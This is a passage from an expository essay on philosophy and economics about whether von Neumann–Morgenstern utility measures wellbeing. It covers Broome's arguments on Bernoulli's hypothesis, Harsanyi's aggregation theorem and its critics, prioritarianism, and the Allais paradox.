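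The economist Amartya Sen replied in the same journal with *Utility: Ideas and Terminology* (1991), and Broome answered him in *A Reply to Sen* (1991). Sen cites works on both sides of Broome's distinction, with Bentham and Mill on one side and Gérard Debreu's *Theory of Value* on the other. Sen did not want to defend the idea that the utility function measures wellbeing. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, cites a 1977 paper by Sen and counts him among those who had forcefully separated utility from wellbeing. So Broome and Sen agreed that the theorem alone does not make utility a measure of wellbeing, and one can accept this without accepting Broome's rule about the word "utility".

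The rule has the awkward result that utilitarianism is no longer a theory about utility. Broome still uses the name for the view that wellbeing should be added up. But he thinks the old usage of "utility" has done real damage, and by the time of *Lessons from economics* many philosophers had adopted it too.

### Betterness in place of preference

The lesser damage is that the ambiguity encourages economists to assume that one thing is better for a person than another exactly when she prefers it. Broome calls this the preference-satisfaction theory of good in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999). He uses "better for" broadly, to include what is fun as well as what is prudent. In his example, he used to brush his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he believed it was good for them, but then his dentist began to hint that it was wearing them out. If the dentist was right, Broome preferred the thorough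 brushing although a quick swish would have been better for him.

Most supporters of the theory will reply that they meant the preferences a person would have if she were rational and well informed. Broome thinks this is nearer the truth, but another of his examples raises a problem for it too. A river runs through a valley, and everyone knows that it will soon breach its dikes and ruin the farmers on one side. The farmers on the other side will grow rich because they will have fewer competitors. The government could prevent the flood with expensive works, which would leave everyone modestly prosperous. Broome assumes that ruin is so dire, and modest prosperity so comfortable, that building the works is clearly better.

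The farmers, however, are optimists. Suppose each gives ruin a utility of 0, modest prosperity 0.7 and wealth 1, and believes that her own side has an 80% chance of escaping. Going without the works then has an expected utility of 0.8 for her, so all the farmers vote against them. None of them need be irrational or badly informed, because the flood is a unique event and nobody can say what its correct probability is. But no single probability can make all of them right, because if one side has an 80% chance of escaping, the other has a 20% chance, and the works are better for the farmers there.

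A defender of ideal preferences could answer that perfectly informed farmers would know which way the river would go, and that those on the doomed side would then want the works. This answer preserves the theory, but it relies on preferences even further from the ones economists observe. Broome is inclined to think that the works should not be built, since everyone is against them. He sees no contradiction in this, because respect for people's choices is a reason to do what they want but does not make what they want better for them.

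*Weighing goods* (Broome, 1991) therefore applies utility theory directly to good. The proof of the theorem does not depend on what the relation ≻ stands for, so we can read *p* ≻ *q* as "*p* is better for a person than *q*". If this relation satisfies the axioms, there is a function *u* whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery (Broome says "prospect") is better for her. Broome does the same with general betterness, which ranks lotteries by how good they are overall rather than for anyone in particular.

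Broome expected economists to suspect him of paternalism. He replied that his approach is more general, because it covers both people whose good depends entirely on their preferences and people whose good does not. Claiming that a person's good exists does not imply that anyone else should decide what it is or force it on her.

The axioms need a new defence when they are applied to betterness instead of preferences. The usual argument for transitivity is that a reasonable person who found a circle in her preferences would want to correct it, but she can't correct what is better for her in the same way. One could try to show that rational preferences satisfy the axioms and then identify what is better for each person with what some rational person would prefer. In *The Coherence of Good*, a chapter of the same book, Broome (1991) considers this approach and concludes that it cannot completely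 succeed. He still holds that betterness satisfies the axioms, both for individuals and in general.

Completeness looks like the hardest of the axioms to defend. It requires that, for the graduate who couldn't decide between law and music, either one career is better than the other or the two are so exactly equal that another $1,000 from the law firm would make law the better life. The preface to *Ethics out of Economics* lists the place of incommensurable values among the questions the earlier book had left open.

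If we accept the axioms for betterness, *u* ranks outcomes and lotteries according to the person's good. It doesn't follow that twice the difference in *u* represents twice the difference in good.

### From risk to utility to risk to good

Broome calls a function *expectational* if its expected value represents a ranking of lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's does. To say that such a function measures a person's good cardinally is to say that

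*u* = *aw* + *b*,

where *w* is her good and *a* and *b* are constants, with *a* greater than zero. Broome's name for this claim is *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, since Bernoulli seems to have assumed it in 1738.

If the equation holds, the expected value of *u* is *a* times the expected value of *w*, plus *b*, so the lottery with the higher expected good is always better. Conversely, if lotteries are always ranked by expected good, then *w* is an expectational function, and by the uniqueness part of the theorem *u* must be a positive affine transformation of it. Broome says that risk to good is then *neutral*, meaning that a lottery is exactly as good for a person as getting its expected amount of good for certain, however widely the possible amounts differ.

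That is a strong assumption, and Broome thinks economists most likely arrived at it by an argument of this kind:

1. A person's preferences are neutral about risk to her utility.
2. Her utility is her good.
3. So her preferences are neutral about risk to her good.

The first premise is true by definition if "utility" means the value of an expectational function, because we assign its numbers so that the person is indifferent between options with the same expected utility. The second premise is true by definition if "utility" means wellbeing. No single meaning makes both true by definition, so the conclusion does not follow.

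Kenneth Arrow recognized as early as 1951 that the theorem does not show that utility measures welfare. One could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square, and describe a person as maximizing the expected value of the square root of this new "utility". Her behaviour would be the same. Their scale makes the laws of rational behaviour more convenient to state, but in Arrow's view it has nothing to do with welfare. If it did, he wrote, people's tastes for gambling would govern how society distributes its income.

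John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, took the opposite view. In 1975 he denied that a von Neumann–Morgenstern function merely indicates someone's attitude to risk. It is, "as its name shows", a utility function, and so its main task is to indicate how much subjective importance she attaches to her various goals. This is very nearly the argument in the list. Broome objects that Harsanyi has mistaken a piece of economists' jargon for English, and has misread the jargon as well, since neither the English word nor the official definition means subjective importance. (Harsanyi had a much better argument available, in Broome's opinion, from his own theorem about adding up utilities.)

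Broome's example from philosophy is an influential 2009 article by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. They use "utility" to mean how well a person's life is going, and also assume that it is expectational. This commits them to Bernoulli's hypothesis without an argument for it.

Confusion over a word can't be the whole explanation, though. Bernoulli made the same assumption while writing in Latin about *emolumentum*, and Broome accepts that terminology did not confuse him. Dietrich mentions a more practical motive. Economists can work out von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from people's choices, or from their statements about which of two risky options is better for them, while the critics have lacked a rival measure that needs no more evidence than that. An economist who understands the distinction may still use *u* for wellbeing for lack of an alternative.

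### An hour for certain, or two hours or none

Broome tests Bernoulli's hypothesis on a person for whom the goodness of a day equals the number of hours she spends thinking through deep problems in philosophy. She can have one hour for certain, or an even chance of two hours or none. The expected good is one hour either way, so the hypothesis implies that the two options are equally good for her. Broome does not find this attractive, and he thinks it quite plausible that the certain hour is better.

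The axioms allow this. Suppose that *u* = √*w*. The certain hour has a utility of 1, while the lottery has an expected utility of ½ × √2 + ½ × 0 ≈ 0.71 and is only as good as half an hour for certain. Any ranking of lotteries by the expected value of a function, including this one, satisfies order, independence and continuity. For example, if each option has an even chance of being replaced by four hours, the certain hour still ranks higher, as independence requires, with an expected utility of 1.5 against about 1.35. The risk would also be bad for her under any other function of *w* that rises at a decreasing rate, and good for her under one that rises at an increasing rate.

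Broome regards this as a small step beyond Bernoulli, who had shown that one can evaluate gambles by an average without being neutral about risk to money. If the good that money brings is its square root, as Cramer supposed, then an even chance of $200 or nothing, which pays $100 on average, is worth $50 to someone neutral about risk to good. If utility is in turn the square root of good, the same gamble is worth only $12.50.

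Someone who sees only the person's choices can't tell how many steps she has taken. Dietrich describes four explanations of a single flattening utility curve for wealth, and the table gives a numerical version of them. In each row, utility is the square root of money, so $100 for certain is as good as an even chance of $400 or nothing.

| Good from *x* dollars | Utility from good *w* | Good from $100 | Average good in the lottery | Risk to good |
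|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *w*^(1/2) | 100 | 200 | bad |
| *x*^(1/2) | *w* | 10 | 10 | neutral |
| *x*^(3/4) | *w*^(2/3) | 31.6 | 44.7 | slightly bad |
| *x*² | *w*^(1/4) | 10,000 | 80,000 | very bad |

Bernoulli's hypothesis holds only in the second row. The axioms allow the last row, where each extra dollar does more good than the one before, though that is hard to believe of money.

However, the example of the hours isn't decisive against the hypothesis. Many people who favour the certain hour will do so because they feel that going from no philosophy to an hour of it matters more than going from one hour to two. They forget that, in the example, the second hour brings exactly as much good as the first. Someone who keeps this in mind may find the certain hour much less attractive. One can also ask what would make the second hour bring as much good as the first, since a clock measures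 only their length.

### Weighing a possible gain against a possible loss

Broome suggests that one amount of good is greater than another if it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other to determine an overall value. Risky choices are one case where this weighing happens. His suggestion is plausible, and it leads to an argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis.

Suppose that outcome *x* is better for someone than *y*, that *y* is better for her than *z*, and that *y* for certain is better for her than an even chance of *x* or *z*. Compared with *y*, the lottery gives her equal chances of a gain (*x* instead of *y*) and a loss (*z* instead of *y*). Since the lottery is worse for her overall, the possible loss must count for more than the possible gain. So we might say that the difference in good between *y* and *z* is greater than the difference between *x* and *y*.

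Expectational utility agrees. Since *y* is better than the lottery,

*u*(*y*) > ½*u*(*x*) + ½*u*(*z*),

and if we double both sides and rearrange, we get

*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*) > *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*).

Other probabilities give the ratio between a gain and a loss. Suppose an operation will either restore a woman's poor hearing or leave her deaf, and that with a 75% chance of success it is exactly as good for her as doing nothing. Three quarters of the gain then balances one quarter of the loss, so the loss is three times the gain in utility and, on this argument, in good. With enough such comparisons, utility measures her good cardinally.

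Von Neumann and Morgenstern's test with tea, coffee and milk had the same form. They used it to estimate which of two preferences was greater, whereas Broome's argument concerns what it means for one amount of good to be greater than another. If his argument is right, the example of the hours was badly described. When the certain hour is better than the lottery, the first hour must contain more good than the second, so the amount of good can't be the number of hours.

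Broome calls this a weak argument. The certain outcome *y* may be better than the lottery because the loss is larger than the gain, but it may also be better because risk to a person's good is itself bad, and the argument ignores this second possibility. With *u* = √*w*, someone who thinks that risk is bad will say that the two hours are equally good and that the uncertainty is as bad as losing half an hour, whereas someone who accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis will say that the first hour contains 1 unit of good and the second only 0.41, and that the uncertainty is not bad in itself. They will still agree about which of any two lotteries is better for her.

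Hilary Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, doubts that there is much to disagree about here. She argues, tentatively, that before decision theory, words such as "wellbeing" did not refer to one precise quantity. Several cardinal scales, all ranking outcomes alike, fitted the way people used these words. On this view, someone who chooses von Neumann–Morgenstern utility as the scale is legitimately making a vague word precise, not confusing two quantities that were already distinct.

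On her view, Bernoulli's hypothesis is closer to a convention than to a discovery about risk. This answers the complaint that the hypothesis is implausible, but it also removes most of what we seemed to learn from it. A person who was right to take the certain hour is still right to take it, and we have merely decided to explain this by the amount of good in the first hour. A convention about one person's lotteries also cannot establish that the same scale is suitable for other purposes, such as deciding whose loss is greater when two people's interests conflict.

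Dietrich thinks the two influences can be separated under an assumption weaker than neutrality. He supposes that a person's attitude to risk in her own good, whatever it is, is the same at every level of good. If an even chance of 1 or 2 units of good is as good for her as 1.4 units for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4 for certain. Bell and Raiffa made a similar assumption about strength of preference. Under Dietrich's assumption, a ranking of lotteries fixes her good up to three numbers: the zero and the unit, which Bernoulli's hypothesis also leaves open, and a third that describes her attitude to risk.

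This is a real gain in generality, but the assumption is still substantive. A person with *u* = √*w* does not satisfy it, because she values an even chance of 1 or 2 units at about 1.457 and an even chance of 2 or 3 at about 2.475, which is slightly more than one unit higher. She still satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Someone who thinks a given risk matters less to people who are already well off might consider her attitude more sensible than a constant one.

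Dietrich places Broome among the most influential defenders of Bernoulli's hypothesis, although Broome calls it very implausible on the face of it in *Lessons from economics*. Broome rejects the inference from the word "utility", but he takes the argument from weighing seriously, provided it can draw support from something other than risky choices. People also have to weigh good at different times in a life, such as a good year in youth against a good year in old age. Broome (1992) considers the hypothesis in connection with this kind of good in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*. In *Lessons from economics*, he relies for support on the weighing of one person's good against another's. If the differences in utility that determine a person's choices between gambles also determined how much her gain counts against someone else's loss, it would be much more plausible that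 they are differences in good.

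## Harsanyi's theorem and the adding up of utilities

For a long time utilitarians gave almost no reason for adding up people's wellbeing instead of combining it in some other way. Greaves notes that Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each person, but never argued for summing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that later utilitarians such as Mill and Henry Sidgwick also took summing for granted.

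By the middle of the twentieth century, economists influenced by Pareto had criticized the idea that one can measure and compare people's satisfactions. The economist Abram Bergson proposed replacing the sum of satisfactions with a social welfare function of any mathematical form, which each person could choose to fit his own ethical judgments. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) starts from this proposal. Harsanyi proved that for anyone who accepts three premises about risk, the function must be a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This is a sum of people's wellbeing only if those utilities measure wellbeing.

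### The three premises

Harsanyi stated his premises in terms of individual and social preferences. Broome (1987), in *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, reinterpreted the theorem in terms of good. In his version the premises are:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for her satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
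3. If two lotteries are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall. If one is better for someone and at least as good for everyone, it is better overall.

Economists call the preference version of the third premise the Pareto principle.

The first premise gives each person a utility function *u*ᵢ, and the second gives a function *V* whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery is better overall. Harsanyi's theorem is that

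*V* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*,

where the weights *a*ᵢ are positive. Since the unit of each *u*ᵢ is arbitrary, we can also choose the units so that every weight is 1.

### Why the function must be a sum

The sum is surprising because none of the premises involves addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with an example. Suppose a banana is the best fruit for both Ann and Bob and a coconut the worst, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.8. We set *V* at 1 if both get bananas and at 0 if both get coconuts, and we want to find *V* if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

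Consider two ways of using a coin toss. In the joint lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the split lottery, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. The lotteries are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the third premise they are equally good overall. Since the value of a lottery is the expected value of *V*,

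½*V*(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½*V*(apple, coconut) + ½*V*(coconut, strawberry),

and doubling both sides gives

*V*(apple, strawberry) = *V*(apple, coconut) + *V*(coconut, strawberry).

In each term on the right, only one person gets anything better than a coconut. An apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana, otherwise a coconut, and Bob has a coconut either way. So the third premise implies that *V*(apple, coconut) is 60% of *V*(banana, coconut). The premises don't determine *V*(banana, coconut), so let it be 0.4. Then *V*(coconut, banana) must be 0.6, because the coin-toss argument also applies to two bananas. We get

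*V*(apple, strawberry) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The same steps work for any other fruits, so *V* is always 0.4 times Ann's utility plus 0.6 times Bob's.

The proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind in 1955 but did not state it until 1992. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

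Someone who cares about equality may object to the comparison of the two lotteries. The split lottery always leaves one person with a coconut and the other with something better, whereas the joint lottery gives either both of them something good or neither of them anything good. If equality matters in itself, the joint lottery seems better overall, even though neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to favour it. Greaves acknowledges that believing equality has intrinsic value is a principled reason to reject the third premise.

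Disagreement about probabilities causes another problem. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that no social ranking can satisfy both the second and the third premise if people's preferences rest on different probabilities. The farmers beside the river disagree in this way, since those on each side think the flood will probably ruin the other side. If there is one correct probability, stating the premises in terms of good avoids the problem, because that probability is the same for every farmer.

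Economists who work only with preferences can instead apply the third premise only to outcomes, where beliefs about probabilities seem not to matter. Broome replies that it is hard to find outcomes for which such beliefs don't matter. For instance, whether someone prefers to swim with friends depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp.

### A sum of utility and a sum of good

Suppose now that the outcomes are distributions of wellbeing, so that (4, 9) means that Ann has 4 units and Bob has 9. Ann's utility then depends only on her own wellbeing, and Bob's only on his. Suppose also that it makes no difference who has which level. If Ann at *w* and Bob at *v* is as good as Ann at *v* and Bob at *w*, then

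*u*_Ann(*w*) + *u*_Bob(*v*) = *u*_Ann(*v*) + *u*_Bob(*w*).

Bob's function therefore differs from Ann's by the same amount at every level of wellbeing. This constant never affects which distribution has the higher sum, so we can use a single function *u* for both.

If *u* = √*w*, as in one version of the example about hours of philosophy, the total of utility and the total of good can rank distributions differently:

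| Distribution | Total utility | Total good |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| (9, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Harsanyi's premises imply that (4, 4) is better, while utilitarianism implies that (9, 0) is. So if utility is the square root of good, the theorem is an argument against utilitarianism and for *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Raising someone's good from 0 to 4 adds 2 to total utility, while raising it from 4 to 9 adds only 1, even though the second gain in good is larger.

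Four years before Harsanyi published the theorem, Arrow made a remark about squaring utilities that applies here. In this example, the squares of the utilities are the amounts of good. Harsanyi's social ranking stays the same if we describe it using these amounts, but it then goes by the sum of their square roots rather than the sum of the amounts themselves.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark turned this into the standard objection to Harsanyi. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish two points in it. Sen complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" and so could not show that social welfare is their sum. Harsanyi had added up numbers that predict choices between lotteries, whereas the classical utilitarians wanted to add up welfare. Weymark argued that even the additive form is a convention,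 because any other increasing function of *u* would represent the same preferences. He concluded that "no significance should be attached" to whether the social welfare function is linear.

Sen's point is sound, and the table illustrates it. Weymark is right that linearity depends on how we choose the numbers, but the theorem also rules out some rankings whatever numbers we choose. Broome describes a rule that multiplies people's wellbeing in pairs and adds the products. Suppose Ann and Bob can have wellbeing levels of either (1, 5) or (3, 2), and a third person, Carol, is equally well off in both cases. If Carol has half a unit, the rule gives 8 for (1, 5) and 8.5 for (3, 2). If she has 2 units, it gives 17 for (1, 5) and 16 for (3, 2). So under this rule, which option is better depends on how well off Carol is, although the choice doesn't affect her. Broome finds nothing obviously wrong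 with the rule, but no sum of utilities can produce such a ranking, so anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has to reject it.

### Harsanyi's answer to Sen

Harsanyi's first reply was that utility expresses subjective importance. Broome objects that this claim rests on the word "utility". He adds that we could use "subjective importance" for whatever governs a person's decisions under risk, but we would then need a further argument that this kind of importance matters in ethics.

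Harsanyi gave a different reply in 1977, which Greaves quotes. He thought Sen was willing to choose policies by adding up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but refused to call those utilities welfare. Harsanyi called this a "camouflage operation" to conceal that one is a utilitarian.

But if there is another way to measure good, the disagreement is about more than names, because a utilitarian who uses the other measure may favour (9, 0), which Harsanyi's rule rejects. Sen believed he had such a measure. He wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what welfare numbers can mean if they are not von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers. The other replies that they reflect his views about people's levels of welfare and the gaps between them, and that he reaches these views by introspection.

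### One quantity for risks and for people

Broome thinks Harsanyi could have made a much better case from his own theorem. Broome's argument about weighing gains against losses in one person's lotteries was weak because it left out the possibility that risk to a person's good is itself bad. The theorem adds a second kind of weighing, between different people, in which the same utilities count.

Suppose that *u* = √*w*, and that a person at *w* = 4 can take a gamble that will either raise her to 9 or drop her to 0. The gamble is as good for her as staying at 4 if its chance of success is two thirds, so the loss counts for twice as much as the gain. Now suppose that three people are at 4, and that we can raise two of them to 9 by letting the third drop to 0. Total utility is 6 either way, so one person's loss again counts for twice as much as another's gain.

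If one amount of good is greater than another when it counts for more in the weighing, then utility has a strong claim to measure good. Someone who insists that the step from 4 to 9 brings more good than the step from 0 to 4 must explain why it counts for less. In the one-person case, she can say that risk is bad. The choice between (4, 4, 4) and (9, 9, 0) involves no risk, so there she has to say that inequality is bad, and that its badness exactly matches the badness of risk.

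Broome finds this match surprising, because fairness matters when we weigh one person's interests against another's but not when we weigh one person's risks. He treats the match as a reason to think that utility measures good, but one could also treat it as a reason to doubt the premises. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the two kinds of weighing should differ because only one of them raises questions of fairness. Broome answers that this view requires them to reject one of Harsanyi's three premises, but that they seem to accept them all.

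Other critics do reject a premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond rejected the second. He thought that if it would be equally good for either of two people to have a benefit, it could be better to toss a coin for it than to give it outright to one of them. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this. The philosopher David McCarthy has developed a version of prioritarianism that also rejects the second premise, and Wlodek Rabinowicz has developed one that rejects the third. Broome's argument doesn't work against any of them, because it relies on the theorem.

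In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still has reservations about their defence of Harsanyi.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen in another way. They accept the independent concept of good he asked for, and imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's good. They assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's second and third premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, she must then also rank the riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities. If the outcomes are varied enough, the two sums always give the same ranking only if each person's utility is a positive affine transformation of that person's good. Utility equal to the square root of good fails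 this test, since it reverses the ranking of (4, 4) and (9, 0).

A utilitarian who kept *u* = √*w* and ranked lotteries by their expected total of good would sometimes recommend a lottery that is worse for everyone. Suppose that Ann and Bob can either have 4 units of good each for certain or take a single coin toss that gives both of them 9 or both of them 0. The expected total is 9 with the toss and 8 without it, so the utilitarian would favour the toss. But Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 1.5 with the toss and 2 without it, so the toss is worse for both of them.

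Fleurbaey and Mongin present this as an answer to Sen, not as a new foundation for utilitarianism. The imaginary observer had decided to add up people's good before considering lotteries. Prioritarians do not accept that sum, so they can keep Harsanyi's premises and the square root.

### Greaves on what utilitarians meant

Sen's objection works only if "wellbeing" refers to a definite quantity that might differ from utility. Greaves's view that the word was too vague for this, at least before the 1940s, is therefore a defence of Harsanyi. She compares the case to asking whether a cubic box twice as big needs a door twice as wide. The question has no answer, because "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume, but everyone still agrees about which of two boxes is bigger. Similarly, people could agree about which of two lives was better without having settled what it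 would mean for one improvement to be twice as large as another.

Greaves thinks Harsanyi may have assumed that a quantity has no meaning unless one can measure it, while Sen assumed that he could grasp amounts of wellbeing by introspection. She finds both assumptions untenable. Physicists can't measure mass without relying on other theoretical notions such as force, yet "mass" has a meaning. But someone who claims to know by introspection whether the prime minister's house is "blorg" hasn't given the word a meaning.

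In her view, the right meaning for a word is one that makes good sense of what people have said with it and isn't too artificial. She suggests that utility does fairly well by this standard. We derive it from judgments about which lotteries are better for a person, so a difference in utility has some connection with how much a change matters to that person, which a scale based on brain states might lack. Harsanyi was therefore making a vague word precise when he identified wellbeing with utility, much as a physics textbook does when it stipulates one of the two meanings of "mass" in relativity theory. Given his premises, utilitarianism in this precise sense is true, except that the weights may be unequal.

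This is a good answer to the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject. But if the old word was vague, someone else could make it precise in another way and describe the same theorem as a proof of prioritarianism. Greaves thinks that utility fits what people have said about wellbeing better than a brain-based scale would. But she concedes that a brain-based scale may be less artificial, and she calls her discussion sketchy and somewhat inconclusive.

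### What a prioritarian must supply

Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, writes the prioritarian's rule as

*G* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + *f*(*g*₃) + …,

where *G* is the overall value, *g*₁ is the first person's wellbeing and so on, and *f* is a curve that flattens as wellbeing rises. If prioritarians accept Harsanyi's premises, *f* is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. If they also measure wellbeing by that utility, *f* becomes a straight line and the priority for the worse off disappears. They therefore need another measure of wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss several candidates:

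- *Numbers of people.* Health economists ask how many people in one condition we would have to help to do as much good as by helping one person in another. This method assumes that the good of different people adds up, so a prioritarian can't use it.
- *Years of life.* One can ask how many years in poor health are as good for someone as one year in good health. This assumes that good adds up over time, so that a ninetieth year does as much good as a twentieth in the same state of health.
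- *Noticeable differences.* If wellbeing is pleasure, one can count the smallest steps in pleasure that a person can notice. Greaves objects that there may be many more such steps between two high levels than between two low ones that we would consider equally far apart.
- *The brain.* Pleasure might correspond to something with its own natural scale, such as how often certain neurons fire. Nobody knows yet whether it does, and the same change in the brain might do more good in some circumstances than in others.
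- *Exchanges.* One can compare changes directly, and judge whether exchanging *y* for *x* is as good for someone as exchanging *z* for *y*. If it is, then *y* is halfway between *x* and *z*.

Alt measured strength of preference by comparing exchanges, and the same method can be applied to a person's good. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call it the most general method because it places no substantive constraints on wellbeing, and it looks like the best choice for a prioritarian. She could say that 4.5 units are halfway in good between 0 and 9, even though only 2.25 units for certain are as good as an even chance of 9 or 0. However, she has to judge the size of benefits directly, as Sen did. If Broome asks where two equal benefits count equally, she can't point to risky choices or choices between people.

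She also has to accept that risk is as bad for each person as inequality is for society. If she wants two people's gains from 4 to 9 to balance one person's loss from 4 to 0, she must say that nobody at 4 should take a gamble between 9 and 0 unless its chance of success is at least two thirds. The proper attitude to risk in one's own good must therefore be the same for everyone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think that if there is only one correct attitude, neutrality is the obvious candidate because it is symmetrical. This supports Bernoulli's hypothesis, but not very strongly, since being cautious about one's own good doesn't seem to be an error.

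### Comparing different people's utilities

Even if utility measures each person's good, we may not be able to compare one person's units with another's. Suppose we have one spare banana, which could replace either Ann's apple or Bob's strawberry. On their original scales, Ann would gain 0.4 and Bob 0.2. If we multiply Bob's utilities by 3, he would gain 0.6. His new scale represents his good as well as the old one did, but now the banana seems to do more good if Bob gets it than if Ann does.

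The weights in Harsanyi's theorem determine who should get the spare banana. With weights of 0.4 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob, giving it to Ann adds 0.16 to *V* and giving it to Bob adds 0.12. But we obtained these weights from a judgment about how good it would be overall for only Ann to have a banana. Someone who put this at 0.2 instead of 0.4 would satisfy the three premises equally well, but would give the spare banana to Bob. In the square-root example, we got equal weights by assuming that it makes no difference who has which level of wellbeing, which presupposes that we can tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

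Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a dispute about whether Harsanyi's theorem presupposes comparisons of utility between people. Broome argued in 1987 that it does. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had claimed in 1971 that one can instead derive the comparisons from people's preferences and a social ranking one judges to be fair. Harsanyi held that anyone who satisfies the theorem's premises must act as if she made such comparisons, whether or not they have a factual basis. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with him, because the numbers their proof adds up are contributions to overall value, which are already on one scale. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone who is still deciding which person should receive a good.

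According to Broome, this problem has led a great many economists to abandon utilitarianism. They thought a measure of wellbeing has to come from people's preferences, and nothing in Ann's preferences or Bob's shows whose are stronger. That left them with little more than the Pareto principle, which ranks one option above another only when nobody prefers the second.

Harsanyi tried to base comparisons of utility between people on what he called extended preferences. These are preferences between whole lives, including the tastes of the person who lives them, such as a preference for being Antony over being Cleopatra. To compare a new car for himself with a new sailboat for a friend, he would ask how much utility a sailboat would bring him if he had taken up sailing and had his friend's skill.

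Harsanyi had used a similar idea in a 1953 argument for utilitarianism. He imagined someone who must choose a society to live in without knowing who she will be, with an equal chance of being each of its members. If she is rational, she maximizes her expected utility, which is the average of the utilities she would have as each person. Since all the societies have the same number of members, the one with the highest average also has the highest total. Like the 1955 theorem, this argument supports utilitarianism only if utility measures wellbeing. It also requires the chooser to have extended preferences, such as a preference between being Ann with an apple and being Bob with a strawberry. Such preferences already compare Ann's good with Bob's, but two people who both know Ann and Bob well might still have different ones.

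## How outcomes are described and what the axioms then rule out

Harsanyi's chooser ranks outcomes such as being Ann with an apple, which specify who the chooser would be as well as what they would have. How much an outcome includes also matters when only one person is involved. A utility function assigns one number to each outcome, so two situations that count as the same outcome must have the same utility. The Allais paradox, the most famous counterexample to expected utility theory, depends on treating different situations as the same outcome.

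### The Allais choices

Suppose you can choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In a second choice, you can have either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. (Allais used 100 million and 500 million francs.) Many people would take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports this pattern for a similar pair of choices with prizes of about $2,400.

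No utility function fits both choices. With sums in millions, you take the sure million only if

*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

You take the 10% chance of $5 million only if

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) gives

0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1),

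which contradicts the previous result.

To see which axiom the choices violate, imagine that you draw one of 100 numbered balls:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

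In each choice, balls 12 to 100 bring the same prize whichever option you take. You can ignore those balls under the independence axiom, and the two choices are then identical.

Allais thought the 1% chance of nothing matters more when the alternative is a certain fortune than when you will probably get nothing either way. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that Allais was arguing about "the rational man", not predicting what ordinary people do. Savage and Raiffa replied that anyone who chooses this way makes an error and should correct it. Buchak's theory allows both choices (for instance with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and *u*(*x*) = √*x*), but it gives up independence.

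### Disappointment as part of the outcome

Another reply keeps both the choices and the axiom. Getting nothing when you could have had a million for sure may be worse than simply getting nothing. If we count it as a different outcome, 0\*, the preference for the sure million implies only that

0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0\*),

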